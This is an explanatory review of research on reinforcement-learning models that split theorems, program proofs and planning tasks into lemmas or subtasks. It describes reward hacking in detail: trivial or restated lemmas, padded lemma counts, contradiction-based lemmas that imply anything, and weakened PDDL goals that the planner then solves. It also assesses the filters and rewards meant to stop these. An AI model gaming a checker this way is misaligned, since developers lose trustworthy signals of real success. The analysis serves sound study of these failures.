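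Dong and colleagues therefore added two filters. They discarded any proof in which a proposed lemma directly implied the theorem, and deleted any lemma the proof didn't need. These filters would remove both the restatement and 2 + 2 = 4. But a lemma that contains nearly all of the theorem's difficulty could still pass if deriving the theorem from it takes a little more work.

The table shows the percentage of theorems proved, with 16 attempts allowed per theorem on the first two test sets and 64 on the third, miniF2F. The first two sets come from the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), a library of Isabelle proofs.

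| Training | AFP test | AFP 2023 | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no lemmas | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no lemmas | 42.4% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| Imitation, with lemmas | 40.8% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, with lemmas | 45.5% | 39.5% | 39.3% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model that proposes lemmas by 4.7 and 3.0 points on the two AFP sets. Much of this gain only offset the harm done by teaching it to propose lemmas. Compared with a model trained by plain imitation without lemmas, it scores 2.1 and 0.1 points higher on the AFP sets and slightly lower on miniF2F. It failed to propose meaningful lemmas on miniF2F, perhaps because those problems seldom need splitting.

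Of the lemmas that the model proved during training, 37.7% were not in the training data. This figure overstates how much new mathematics the model found, because some of these lemmas only rephrased existing ones. Others didn't lead to a proof of the theorem the model proposed them for. For the theorem that the shortest path from a point to itself has length 0, the model proposed the lemma that no path between two points is shorter than the shortest one. It proved this lemma, but its proof of the theorem was wrong.

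Dong and colleagues regard the rephrased lemmas as extra practice, which seems fair. Their main results don't include a run without the two filters, so we can't tell how much gaming the filters prevented. More recently, *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* also reports success in training a model to split proofs into lemmas, and reports that splitting helped training get past plateaus.

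### A reward for simpler lemmas

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, applied the idea to programs. In one task, a function has to return the only number that appears once in a list where every other number appears twice. The theorem states that the function always does this. An 8-billion-parameter model splits the theorem into lemmas and then proves them.

A split is rewarded only if it passes two checks. Lean must accept a proof of the theorem that explicitly uses every lemma, which is stricter than Ren and colleagues' rule that a proof should contain every planned lemma. A program then tries random inputs on each lemma and rejects the whole split if it finds a counterexample. Without this test, the decomposer could propose a lemma that some list is empty and has a positive length. This lemma implies every theorem, because anything follows from a contradiction, but no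 solver can prove it.

The reward for a split that passes depends on how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal *G*:

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{\bar d}{d(G)},\; 0\right), \qquad \bar d = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{d(L_i)/T}$$

Here *d* is the number of logical and program operators in a statement, and *T* sets how smoothly the formula combines the lemmas' counts. The result, *d̄*, is close to the largest count. In the example, the theorem has 18 operators and two good lemmas have 7 and 8. The table shows the rewards for an illustrative *T* of 1.

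| Lemmas | *d̄* | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The two good lemmas | 8.31 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus a trivial lemma with one operator | 8.31 | 0.54 |
| The same, with the longer lemma stated twice | 8.86 | 0.51 |
| The theorem restated | 18 | 0 |

Adding a lemma always raises *d̄* at least slightly, so padding never increases the reward. A restatement earns no reward. The operator count is the weak point, because a short statement can be very hard to prove, as Fermat's Last Theorem is. A decomposer could therefore earn a high reward for a compact lemma that no solver can prove. Li and colleagues list this purely syntactic measure as a limitation.

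Even after training, Lean rejected 45–59% of the model's attempted splits on three sets of tasks, and random testing found a false lemma in 32–46% of runs on the same tasks. These rates don't show what the model would have learned if its reward had not included the checks.

The main ablations varied the models while using the same checks. On Verina, a set of 189 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% without splitting them. It proved 54.4% with lemmas from GPT-5.2 Pro and 58.2% with lemmas from the trained decomposer. When the trained model also proved the lemmas, the system proved 68.8%. The decomposition was clearly useful, but most of the skill came from imitating stronger models. The same system already proved 66.1% before reinforcement learning, so the reward added about five tasks in a single run. We therefore don't know how the reward would hold up under much heavier training.

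### Rewarding the number of lemmas

Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, used a reward that is much easier to inflate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite finished Lean proofs, and one goal was to maximise the number of separate subproofs. Their count uses several rules of thumb to exclude trivial and duplicate subgoals, but they acknowledge that some debatable splits remain.

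One of their published examples looks like such a split. The theorem compares two systems of logic, and the original one-line proof applies a library result that a system is no stronger than another if its axioms are all among the other's. The rewritten proof has two lemmas. The first is that the axioms are included, which is the substantive part of the proof. The second is that this inclusion implies the theorem, which is just the library result applied to these two systems. Any proof can gain a lemma by splitting "*A*, therefore *F*" into separate proofs of *A* and of "*A* implies *F*".

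A reward can also favor copying even if it doesn't count anything. In *CompassPlay* (2026), a proposer receives a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a related one for the solver to practise on. The proposer's reward is higher when training on the new proof would change the solver's weights in the same direction as training on the old one. An exact copy would match perfectly, so one version multiplies the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem differs from the original.

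### Plans for an easier task

In all of these systems, the model receives the formal theorem and can't change it. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the model writes the formal statement itself. The model translates a planning task from ordinary language into PDDL, a language for describing the available actions, the starting position and the goal. A conventional planning program then searches for a plan that reaches the goal.

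The planner can check a plan only against the model's translation of the task. Suppose the task is to put block A on block B and block B on block C. If the model writes only "A on B" as the goal, the planner finds a valid plan for an easier task, and the model gets full reward.

The table shows average results on four kinds of planning task. A result is faithful if the planner succeeds and the translation matches a reference version of the task. LLM+P is an existing method that prompts a model to write the translation.

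| Method | Planner finds a plan | Faithful | Unfaithful share of the solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P with Qwen2.5-7B, no training | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on planner success only | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Full method without its Judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Full method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

When the reward depended only on planner success, the planner solved more tasks than with LLM+P, but faithful translations accounted for none of the increase. The most common fault was a weakened goal, which occurred in 38.4% of the unfaithful translations. This is reward hacking, even though the planner made no mistakes.

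In the full method, a single model plays three roles. The Actor writes the translation, the Judge predicts whether the planner will succeed, and the Editor repairs the translation up to five times using the planner's error messages. The Actor earns 1 if its first draft succeeds, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score. Zhang and colleagues reward the first draft separately because a good enough Editor could repair almost anything, so rewarding only the repaired version would give a correct draft and a wrong one the same reward.

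It is unclear why the Judge makes translations more faithful, since its training data doesn't show which ones are faithful. It is trained to predict the planner's verdict, so a perfect Judge would give every solved task a score of 1, including those with weakened goals. The actual Judge gave solved tasks an average of 0.76 when the translation was faithful and 0.48 when it wasn't. Its errors seem to have made it useful, perhaps because distorted translations look unlike those that usually succeed. If so, a Judge that predicted the verdict more accurately would be worse at keeping translations faithful.

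### A theorem about shared weights

Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the fact that the three roles share about 95% of the model's weights. They define the direction of reward hacking as the change in weights that raises the Actor's reward beyond what an increase in correctness would explain:

$$g_{\text{hack}} = \nabla J_A - a\,\nabla C$$

*J*<sub>*A*</sub> is the Actor's expected reward, *C* is the expected correctness, *a* is a positive constant, and ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. According to the theorem, the largest gain from hacking that one small step of fixed size can produce grows in proportion to √*P* if the Actor is a separate model with *P* weights. If the weights are shared, this gain grows at most in proportion to √*h*, where *h* is the number of weights that belong to the Actor alone.

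The result needs three assumptions:

- With shared weights, a step counts only if it leaves the Judge and the Editor unaffected.
- Every possible change to the shared weights affects the Judge or the Editor, so the only steps that count are changes to the Actor's own weights.
- The hacking direction is random, with the same typical size along every weight that the Actor can change.

Each role has about 1.67% of the weights to itself, so the theorem predicts a gain about 7.7 times smaller than with a separate full-size Actor (√(1/0.0167) ≈ 7.7). If a tenth of the shared weights could change without affecting the other roles, the gain would be only about three times smaller.

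The theorem's least plausible assumption is that the other roles stay unaffected. All three roles share weights, so training changes them all at once, and the Judge and the Editor are also trained on planner success. A change that makes the model weaken goals could therefore raise the reward for all three roles, but the theorem excludes such changes. It also covers only a single small training step, whereas reward hacking usually builds up over many steps.

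The experiment with separate models doesn't establish whether reward hacking occurred. On Mystery BlocksWorld, a block-stacking task with disguised names, the shared model solved 71% of tasks and three separate 7-billion-parameter models solved none. But a model that hacks this reward should satisfy the planner more often, so a score of zero suggests that training failed. The ablation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. It gives 0% for the Actor and Editor without a Judge, while the faithfulness comparison gives 13% on the same task for the method without its Judge.

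### Where a checker can define success

Verifying programs is the most promising use outside mathematics, if someone has written a full specification. The specification for the list function rules out every wrong answer. Li and colleagues take such specifications as given and verify one procedure at a time. Most software has no specification this complete, and a decomposer that wrote its own could make it easy to satisfy, just as it could write weak tests.

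Even specifications from established benchmarks need checking. Li and colleagues ran their random tests on the 427 original theorems and found counterexamples to 47, so in those cases either the program or its specification was wrong. Random tests can't detect a specification that is too weak, because the program satisfies it.

Research questions and advice have no such specification. If someone asks whether a drug is worth taking, a program can check the arithmetic in each trial, but not whether the trials measured what matters to the patient or whether the decomposer left out a side effect. Developers could write a formal definition of a good answer and train on that, but the decomposer, like the planning model, would then earn reward for satisfying the definition even if it didn't capture the question. Without such a definition, a person or a model has to judge whether the subtasks cover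 the problem.
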